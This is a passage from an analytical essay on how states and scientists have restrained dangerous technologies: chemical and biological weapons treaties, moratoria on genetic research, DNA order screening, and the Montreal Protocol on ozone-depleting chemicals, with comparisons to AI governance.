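Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, accept that fear of retaliation played a part but doubt that it was enough. American troops used flamethrowers rather than gas against Japanese soldiers dug into caves on the Pacific islands, although gas would have worked well and, in Price and Tannenwald's view, Japan could not have retaliated. It is also unclear why armies should have feared retaliation with gas more than with firebombs, which they used freely. Price and Tannenwald argue that years of legal and moral condemnation had set gas apart from other weapons. The condemnation also discouraged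 armies from preparing to use gas, which partly explains their lack of readiness.

The norm was not absolute. In 1945, General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed using gas against Japan. In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) takes this as evidence that leaders become more willing to break a taboo when it conflicts with another norm they hold.

*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) gives another reason not to credit the norm too much. Between the wars, governments had condemned gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. Restraint at sea collapsed shortly after the war began and restraint in the air followed, while restraint on gas held, so public disgust cannot be the whole explanation. Legro argues that military culture explains the difference, because a service treats an accident as a reason to escalate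 if the weapon suits the way it likes to fight, and otherwise plays the accident down. In December 1943, for example, German bombers at Bari in Italy hit an American ship secretly carrying mustard gas bombs. The gas killed more than 80 servicemen, but neither side escalated.

Deterrence fits the overall pattern best, since the worst violations were against victims who had no gas. Iraq, a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1931, used gas on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with it at Halabja in 1988. The Reagan administration largely played down Iraq's attacks, according to The American Legion (2013). But the norm also had some effect of its own, because armies refrained from using gas in several one-sided wars. Price and Tannenwald cite Korea and the French war in Algeria, among others.

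A ban on use that depends on retaliation also gives every country a reason to own the weapon. When governments met in Paris in January 1989 to reaffirm the Protocol, they were responding partly to the growing number of states able to wage chemical war, according to NTI.

### A production ban without inspectors

Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, or equipment for using them as weapons. They had to destroy any they already owned. Each member is bound whatever the others do, so there is no exception for retaliation. Zanders reports that most parties have since withdrawn their reservations to the Geneva Protocol. The convention does not ban research and allows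 work on vaccines and other defences.

It also has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) explains that the signatories did not believe anyone could verify such a ban, but signed anyway because they did not think a violation would seriously threaten them. British analysts had judged that germ weapons would add a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb".

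The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then broke it on an enormous scale. Around 1974 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines but secretly developed weapons alongside the military's own laboratories. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, said that at its height it employed more than 30,000 people at dozens of sites. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was meant to produce about 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year if war broke out.

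In April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores. At least 66 people died, most of whom had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced suspicions in 1980, but no inspector had the right to visit the site, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. Much of what outsiders learned about the wider Soviet biological weapons programme came from defectors, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

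The United States had unilaterally given up its biological weapons in 1969, and the convention then bound it to stay disarmed while the Soviet Union expanded its programme. Many Soviet scientists assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections the Americans had no accepted way to show that they were not.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent 1995 to 2001 negotiating a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats while learning secrets from drug companies and laboratories working on defences.

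### A production ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. An agency in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks compliance. The convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them:

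| Schedule | Examples | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX and mustard gas, which have almost no civilian use | Each country may hold at most one tonne, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Plants above set amounts must declare their work and accept inspections |
| 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | Plants making more than 30 tonnes a year must declare it, and larger producers face inspections |

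Governments also declare many other chemical plants that could switch to making weapons, and inspectors visit a sample of them. Chemical companies wanted their trade secrets protected, so a plant can limit what inspectors see as long as it finds another way to answer their questions. Any member may demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. No member has ever done so, partly because members fear being wrong or being inspected in return.

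Eight countries declared stocks totalling about 72,000 tonnes, more than 90% of it Russian or American. Inspectors watched the destruction, which Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, well past the final deadline of 2012. The Geneva Protocol had been in force for almost seventy years without requiring any country to destroy its chemical weapons.

Syria shows the limits of inspection. As with North Korea's plutonium, inspectors found evidence of cheating, but governments could not agree on how to respond. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The American Legion observes that chemical weapons prompted foreign governments to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it had not declared everything,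 and international investigators later blamed its forces for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team that had been identifying those responsible.

A treaty between states also does little about private groups unless governments turn it into domestic law. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing about twenty people and injuring thousands. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, and Japan passed a law specifically against making sarin only after the subway attack. The convention now requires its members to make producing chemical weapons a crime. Still, the difficulty of making and spreading these weapons probably saved more lives than any law did. Aum had money, a purpose-built factory and trained chemists, yet the sarin it used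 in Tokyo was impure, and its members spread it by piercing plastic bags with umbrellas. The cult's attempts to kill people with anthrax and botulinum toxin failed.

### Defining a weapon by its purpose

The delegates of 1925 could not work out how to tell a war gas from an industrial one, a problem both conventions avoid. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The biological convention applies a similar test to germs and toxins. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, and Zanders traces it to League committees that took up the question after 1925.

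The criterion automatically covers new inventions. The nerve agent that Russian agents used in 2018 against Sergei Skripal, a former spy living in England, was not on any schedule until 2020, but making it as a poison was already illegal. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how a small American drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules and had a list of 40,000 within hours, many of them predicted to be deadlier than VX. A ban that relied on a fixed list would quickly fall out of date.

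The disadvantage is that inspectors cannot always detect a violation by identifying a substance. Chlorine purifies drinking water and is not a scheduled chemical, but it becomes a weapon when a helicopter crew drops a cylinder of it on a town. Tear gas is legal for police to use on rioters but banned as a method of warfare. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. To enforce a production ban on such materials, inspectors have to judge their intended use from evidence such as quantities, equipment, customers and records. The two strategies therefore overlap, because the production ban works only as well as the judgement about use. That judgement is easy for sarin, since almost nobody has a legitimate reason to make a tonne of it, but much harder for germs, because a laboratory can keep a small, legitimate sample and quickly grow a large amount from it.

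### The conventions in 2025 and 2026

The Geneva Protocol had 146 parties in April 2025, and many lawyers consider its ban on use binding on every state. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. All declared stocks are gone, so inspectors now focus on hidden stocks and on any use of the weapons. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government let inspectors in, and in 2025 the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites to examine. Japan is still destroying chemical shells that its army abandoned in China.

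The war in Ukraine is a harder test. The OPCW has found tear gas in samples that Ukraine collected at the front. In July 2025 German and Dutch intelligence agencies accused Russia of regularly using both tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Russia denies this. If the accusations are true, Russia destroyed some 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under international supervision and then went back to using gas on the battlefield, with chemicals that are easy to obtain.

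The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly 190 members but only a handful of permanent staff, while the OPCW has several hundred. In December 2022 its members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including through verification. They hoped for results by the end of 2025, but the group did not agree on a package by then. In September 2025 President Donald Trump promised an American-led effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. The convention still had no inspectors at the start of 2026, and its next full review is due by 2027.

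### Two explanations of when bans succeed

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that there is no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. They see the germ weapons ban as typical, because such weapons could harm the attacker's own side, nuclear weapons were better at deterring enemies, and the ban mainly affected poorer countries that might have wanted a cheap alternative. They find the same pattern in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which the United States left once the technology began to look workable.

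The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to a counterexample, because the United States and Russia accepted inspections that Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves class as intrusive. Both countries had nuclear weapons and powerful conventional ones by then, so the argument still holds. But it is rather hard to disprove, since almost any weapon that a great power has given up can be said to have had a substitute. Price and Tannenwald also note that military staffs have often thought well of gas. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads and still pursued anthrax weapons through Biopreparat, so a government that has a substitute may sign a ban without complying with it.

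The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe look at the technology instead. In their theory, inspections create two problems. If military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors need more access to catch cheating. If the technology is used widely, that access exposes more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. They tested this on 24 technologies:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
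|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: limits, checked largely by satellite | Warships, tanks and aircraft: limits, with few or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material and chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, modern satellites and biotechnology: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell a "dead zone". The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in it, and they regard its lack of verification as support for their theory. The American objections in 2001 also fit the theory well, because the United States feared that verification would miss cheating and expose secrets.

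Missiles are a good test because their category changed over time. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964. At the time, space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and the United States wanted inspectors at both space and missile facilities. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos and could be distinguished from space rockets by satellite, and the two superpowers agreed on limits.

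The theory is less convincing on why chemical weapons have been so much easier to control than biological ones. Vaynman and Volpe place chemical weapons among the technologies with few uses because only specialised military units handle them. But they describe biological weapons in the same way, and the chemical and biotechnology industries both serve the whole economy. Quantity may explain more of the difference. An army needs thousands of tonnes of gas, which takes large plants and depots, whereas a country can keep a biological programme mostly as know-how and spare fermenters. Politics also mattered. Negotiators worked on a chemical ban for about two decades, during which the chemistry changed little, and the talks advanced quickly only after the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in 1987. Vaynman and Volpe allow for such influences and claim only that technology makes agreement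 easier or harder.

They expect military AI to land in the dead zone, because it will look like civilian AI and be used throughout armies and economies. They suggest that states might do better to agree on behaviour than on capabilities, which is roughly what the delegates chose in 1925. They acknowledge that other countries can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done. After gas attacks, the victims' allies were still there to respond but often chose not to.

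## Genetic research: moratoria called by scientists

Biotechnology falls in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone," where governments have agreed to almost no limits. Biologists have nevertheless paused parts of their own research several times since 1974, without a treaty or inspectors. Advocates of restraint often cite these pauses. The 2023 letter calling for an AI pause cited pauses on heritable human gene editing and on research that alters dangerous pathogens among its precedents.

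### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 scientists could join DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA and insert it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had earlier planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment.

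In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers worldwide to hold off on two kinds of experiments until someone had assessed the risks: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. Most other genetic research could continue. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

They also asked for an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues record in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume if each experiment had containment suited to its risk. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets, or biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes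 of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines.

The guidelines bound scientists who depended on NIH money, but compliance weakened when scientists were competing for an important result. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing rivals to copy the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

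No disaster followed, and NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages from 1978 until most experiments could be done in ordinary laboratories. In August 2026 it proposed replacing them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a policy that would cover all biohazards but place lighter requirements on low-risk research.

The pause had few drawbacks. It lasted about seven months, and human insulin made by altered bacteria was on sale by 1982. The pause probably prevented little harm, since the hazards turned out to be small, though Berg and his colleagues could not have known that in 1974.

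Critics complain that Asilomar left out misuse and the public. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering people off the agenda, and nearly everyone involved in the decisions was a scientist. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos says that technical discussion crowded out any talk of who the technology would affect, and that the participants began work on guidelines only after lawyers brought up liability.

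Berg responded that time was short, accidents were the urgent problem, and scientists and governments could deal with the other questions as they became pressing. Defenders also point out that reporters attended and that this openness helped win the public's trust.

The defence is weaker for leaving out the public than for leaving out misuse. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a board of local residents studied them. The board then let the work proceed with a few extra safeguards. Ordinary people could evidently judge the matter sensibly, and consulting them did not have to lead to a ban. As for misuse, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat at about this time, and its scientists went on to engineer bacteria that resisted antibiotics, which was one of the things Berg's letter had asked people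 not to do. But a secret state programme was very unlikely to stop because a conference in California disapproved of it.

### Gene-edited children

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that a child's descendants can inherit the change. It became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create edited children before scientists had shown the procedure to be safe and society broadly agreed to its use.

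At the next summit, in November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui claimed to have created the first gene-edited babies. According to Foong's *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2025), the experiment was meant to make twin girls, Lulu and Nana, resistant to HIV. This aim was hard to justify because doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection. Several American scientists had known of the plan, but none had warned the public. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. Foong's *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2025) reports that he is now free and doing gene-editing research again, without support from the Chinese government.

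In March 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists, including the CRISPR pioneer Emmanuelle Charpentier, proposed a global moratorium until certain conditions were met. *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* (Getz and Dellaire, 2019) explains that it would have stopped people from implanting edited embryos or making children from edited eggs or sperm. Laboratory research could continue, as could treatments that edit a patient's other cells. The director of NIH backed the idea, but BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* describes scientists as divided over it. Governments never jointly adopted the moratorium.

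Domestic law has provided much of the restraint instead. About 70 countries prohibit heritable genome editing, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it. By early 2025 nobody else had announced the birth of an edited child.

In May 2025 three bodies representing the gene and cell therapy field called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. ISCT (2025), the professional society that led the effort, cited the lack of safety evidence, the small number of patients who would need it and the absence of ethical consensus. Another of the three was a trade group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. Its *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists biotechnology organisations among those the three bodies represent. Industry support makes sense because companies that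 treat existing patients have little to gain from edited embryos, and another scandal could damage the whole field.

Other companies do see something to gain from heritable editing, and by November 2025 the three bodies were already responding to their efforts to make it normal. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), the bodies rejected the argument that "the technology is ready". One such company is Preventive, a San Francisco start-up that has raised about $30 million and says it will first find out whether editing can be made safe.

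Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, restate the case for waiting ten years, citing lack of medical need as a main reason. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one. This keeps medical demand for editing low, which makes restraint easier, but it would do little to reduce demand from parents who want taller or cleverer children if editing ever made that possible.

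### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some virologists alter viruses to learn how those viruses might start a pandemic. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. After an outcry, leading flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year, while governments reviewed their safety rules.

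The next pause came from the researchers' main funder, the US government. In October 2014, after staff at federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and flu samples that year, it stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments, which could make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious. The pause covered influenza, SARS and MERS viruses (Reason, 2025). It initially halted 21 projects, but NIH later exempted 10 of them. A review process replaced the pause in December 2017, but the reviewers saw only a handful of projects in the years that followed.

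The argument grew much fiercer after Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, where NIH had helped fund bat coronavirus experiments that never went to the reviewers. Nobody has established whether the pandemic began in a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research* notes that the order also called for a strategy on research done without federal money. The order directed officials to replace the 2024 rules that American universities had just prepared for.

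The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared in July, almost eleven months after the White House's own deadline of September 2025. It bans federal funding for any experiment that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist a vaccine, if the result could seriously harm society. Earlier rules relied on a list of pathogens, but this policy defines the banned research by its possible consequences, so it also covers organisms that nobody has made yet. The general purpose criterion for chemical weapons works in a similar way.

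Like that criterion, they depend on somebody's judgement. Changing which animals a virus can infect is one of the seven outcomes, but researchers routinely adapt human viruses to mice to test drugs. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear the wording is too vague. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should pay for safer laboratories and better training rather than prohibit research that could help prevent disease (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

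Enforcement begins with the researchers, who must declare in writing whether their own project is dangerous. An independent board reviews borderline cases and may audit up to a quarter of the projects declared not dangerous. After a false declaration, a scientist or university can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The government had 90 days to set up the board and about four months to issue detailed guidance. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that projects NIH suspended in June 2025 must stay suspended until agencies have finished both tasks.

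Universities that take federal money must also report their privately funded work of this kind, but the government concedes it needs new legislation to stop such work everywhere. It will also stop funding life sciences research in "countries of concern". This keeps American money out of risky experiments there, but the government loses whatever influence the funding gave it.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. All known life makes its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror organism would have both reversed. Nobody can build one yet. Some of the scientists most worried about mirror organisms once hoped to build them.

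In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the National Science Foundation, and they chose mirror bacteria. The foundation awarded $4 million to one group that year. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells and was at the meeting, told Ornes that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists were there.

Kevin Esvelt of MIT began looking into the dangers at about the same time, with funding from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. In 2022 he described his fears to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, who could not find one either. A larger group then spent months trying to refute the idea. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, was unconcerned at first because he reasoned that the body can make antibodies against any shape. He changed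 his mind when he realised that the cells that detect an invader long before antibodies appear rely on molecules of a particular handedness.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues publicly warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants while largely evading their immune systems. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not attack them, and they could live on nutrients that have no handedness. The paper's 38 signatories argued that built-in safeguards would not be enough, because other scientists could remove them fairly easily once the bacteria existed. They wanted a ban on research aimed at creating mirror organisms and on making a complete mirror genome. They proposed no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs.

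Funders responded quickly. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several in the United States have ruled out funding work to create mirror organisms, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Scientists and ethicists at an Institut Pasteur conference in June 2025 agreed that nobody should create such organisms. The main British public funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. Under the US policy of July 2026, creating mirror organisms counts as dangerous gain-of-function research, which federal agencies may not fund. No group is known to be trying to create them, according to *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026), which puts the technology 10 to 30 years away.

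The harder question is how far short of a living mirror cell research should stop. Kate Adamala, who shared the 2019 grant, thinks it should stop before mirror ribosomes, the cellular machines that assemble proteins, because they would make a mirror organism fairly easy to create. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China wants to build them because they might produce medicines more efficiently than chemists can. Zhu considers a living mirror cell far beyond present science.

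The danger is also uncertain. Some sugars on the surfaces of microbes come in both left- and right-handed forms, and immune systems recognise them. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity researcher in London, thinks laboratories could test, without building any mirror bacteria, how well immune systems would detect them. Simulations that Fady helped to run suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria.

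So far, scientists have given up very little by pausing work on mirror life. Hardly anyone was close to building it, and chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways. A ban on mirror ribosomes would be a better test of restraint, because drug companies might want them.

### Why biologists could pause, and when it fails

Few laboratories could do the work when each pause began, and those that could relied on the same few funders. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* lists NIH and the National Science Foundation as supporters of the meeting. Funders who sign NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) acknowledge their "leverage" and promise to review biological risks before awarding grants.

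Reputation matters too, since scientists need colleagues to review their papers, share materials and offer them jobs. The lack of money to be made also matters. The Asilomar *Summary Statement* said that recombinant DNA had "as yet no practical application".

Each of these conditions can disappear. He Jiankui wanted fame and expected colleagues to admire the result, so concern for his reputation encouraged him to go ahead. Embryo-editing companies have private investors and can look for a country with looser rules. Biopreparat answered to the Soviet state. Some of the scientists who issued the mirror life warning have written, for Think Global Health, that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" and that governments need to make lasting policy while the technology is still out of reach.

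### Screening DNA orders

Rules on use can still help once a technology is too widespread to pause. Most laboratories now order long stretches of DNA from companies instead of making them. Many of these companies compare each ordered sequence with the genes of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They fill orders that don't match as usual. If an order does match, they check who the customer is and why they want the DNA, and can refuse to supply it.

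Screening therefore burdens legitimate researchers far less than a moratorium would. It can also stop people like Aum Shinrikyo's chemists, who would have ignored any appeal from the profession. But a determined buyer can get around it by finding one careless supplier. In an FBI-authorised test, Esvelt's group at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. Screening in the United States has been largely voluntary. Rules written in 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but the executive order of May 2025 called for those rules to be revised or replaced.

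New technology is also making DNA screening less effective. In *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, Tucholski (2026) argues that advances in making and designing DNA undermine oversight based on known sequences and organisms. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign toxins so that their genes no longer resembled the originals, and many got past the screening software. An update to the software caught most of them. Benchtop DNA printers are a further problem because their owners can make DNA without ordering it from a supplier.

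Adamala and colleagues also suggest monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA. This should be easier than screening ordinary DNA while there are few buyers, because an unusually large order would stand out. It would get harder if mirror drugs became a big business.

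## Ozone-destroying chemicals: ending production worldwide

In 1987 governments agreed to limit production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they later ended nearly all of it. Several countries had already tried restricting a single use of these chemicals, so this case also allows a comparison between limiting production and restricting use.

### Why it did not matter who used them

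Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They are cheap, do not burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and for cleaning circuit boards. They are also very stable. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then gives up the oxygen atom and can react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way.

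The losses are worst over Antarctica in spring. According to NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, a ring of wind traps very cold air there, in which clouds form, and reactions involving the cloud particles help chlorine destroy ozone. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops.

A kilogram of CFC from a hospital refrigerator does as much damage as a kilogram from a can of hairspray. The gas leaves a spray can in seconds and a block of foam over decades, but most of it eventually escapes and spreads around the world. One common type, CFC-12, has a lifetime of more than 100 years, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022). Licensing responsible users, as states license drivers, would therefore have achieved little.

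### Restricting spray cans

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. Spray cans then accounted for about half of American CFC use. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all of them, with exceptions for products such as asthma inhalers. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar rules. Manufacturers had little trouble complying, because butane and propane work well in most sprays and cost less.

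World output fell and then recovered. Companies in an industry survey that covered most production outside the communist countries made about 810,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs in 1974, 700,000 in 1977, 600,000 in 1982 and 810,000 again in 1987. By then people were buying more refrigerators, air-conditioned cars and foam insulation, and most other countries still allowed CFCs in sprays.

About half of the fall in CFC output came before the American ban took effect, because worried consumers stopped buying sprays and a recession cut demand. Output stayed below its 1974 level for twelve years, and the total shortfall was roughly two years' production. The delay was useful, but the ban could not stop other uses of CFCs from growing. A worldwide ban on CFC sprays would have cut output further, but growth in other uses would eventually have offset that cut too.

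### Limiting production and consumption

In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs were the cause. The protocol limited each country's production and consumption of CFCs, based on its 1986 levels. It also covered halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

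The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty. A country that makes 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11, imports 10,000 and exports 40,000 therefore has a consumption of 70,000 tonnes, however much of that its citizens release during the year. Officials can calculate this from the records of a few factories and the customs service, without counting the refrigerators that contain the chemical.

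Countries also weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys. A tonne of CFC-11 counted as 1 and a tonne of CFC-115 as 0.6, so a country could give up six tonnes of CFC-11 and make ten of CFC-115 instead. The treaty limited the total damage and let each country decide which uses to cut first.

Members repeatedly tightened the limits. The treaty requires them to review the science at least every four years, and a large majority can bring forward the deadlines for chemicals already covered without every country having to ratify the change. For richer countries the schedule for CFCs changed as follows:

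| Agreement | Limit on CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989 and a 50% cut from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 |

Governments could therefore accept a modest cut in 1987 and decide on a ban once they knew more about the damage and the alternatives. They could also apply for exemptions for essential uses. Asthma inhalers, for example, were exempt for years while companies developed CFC-free versions.

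### Making membership worthwhile

A country that stayed out of the treaty could have gone on making CFCs cheaply and attracted factories from countries that joined. The treaty addressed this partly by restricting trade. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and to list products containing them so that imports of those products could be banned later.

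The treaty also discouraged exports to non-members. Its original text, printed in the East German law gazette Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), barred countries from subtracting such exports from their consumption after 1992. If 15,000 tonnes of the exports in the example above went to non-members, the country could subtract only the other 25,000, and its consumption would rise to 85,000 tonnes. To stay within a limit of 70,000, it would have to give up those exports or cut its own use by the same amount.

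These rules put more pressure on countries outside the treaty as more countries joined. Suppose that giving up CFCs would cost a country 3 units and that losing all its trade in CFCs and products containing them would cost 10. If members account for 20% of that trade, staying out costs 2, so the country stays out. If they account for 40%, staying out costs 4, so it joins. The tipping point is 30%, where the two costs are equal. The treaty could not take effect until it had at least 11 members that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so in this example it would begin well past the tipping point. Much as in the stag hunt, each country does better by joining once enough others have joined.

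The first members needed another reason, and the United States expected large benefits at home. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $20 billion by 2075, and that the benefits, mostly skin cancer deaths avoided, would exceed $1 trillion even if no other country acted. These figures depend heavily on the value placed on a life, but the gap was so wide that the United States would have gained by acting alone even if the estimates were far off, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

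Poorer countries had less reason to act because they had contributed little to the problem and wanted affordable refrigerators. The treaty gave those with low consumption of the chemicals per person ten more years to comply, but China and India still did not join. In 1990 the richer members set up the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching, with $240 million for the first three years if both countries took part. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. South Korea, which exported cars and electronics, also joined in 1992, partly because of the trade rules. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

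In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund to cover 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, though nearly half of this is money left over from earlier years.

### How much depended on substitutes

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It fought restrictions for years and had largely stopped researching substitutes by the early 1980s, when further rules looked unlikely. In 1986 it said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Early in March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three US senators to stop making CFCs. Less than three weeks later, after an international panel reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced it would stop.

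DuPont had little to lose from the treaty because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. A company whose main product was CFCs would have fought much longer. Some critics think DuPont supported the treaty because it expected to sell the substitutes at a higher price, and that probably helped too.

The availability of substitutes only partly explains why governments acted. In 1987, substitutes existed for sprays but were not yet commercially available for car air conditioners and some other uses. NOAA credits the treaty with stimulating the development of replacements. Some users also found ways to do without such chemicals. Electronics companies, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to make boards that needed no cleaning. Still, governments had good reason to expect alternatives, which made CFCs easier to give up, much as having nuclear weapons made it easier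 for great powers to give up germ weapons. If ending CFC production had meant giving up refrigeration, the treaty would almost certainly have failed.

The first replacements, HCFCs, still destroy some ozone. The next, HFCs, do very little harm to ozone but strongly warm the climate. In 2016 members extended the treaty to HFCs through the Kigali Amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world HFC production peaked in 2023 and fell the following year.

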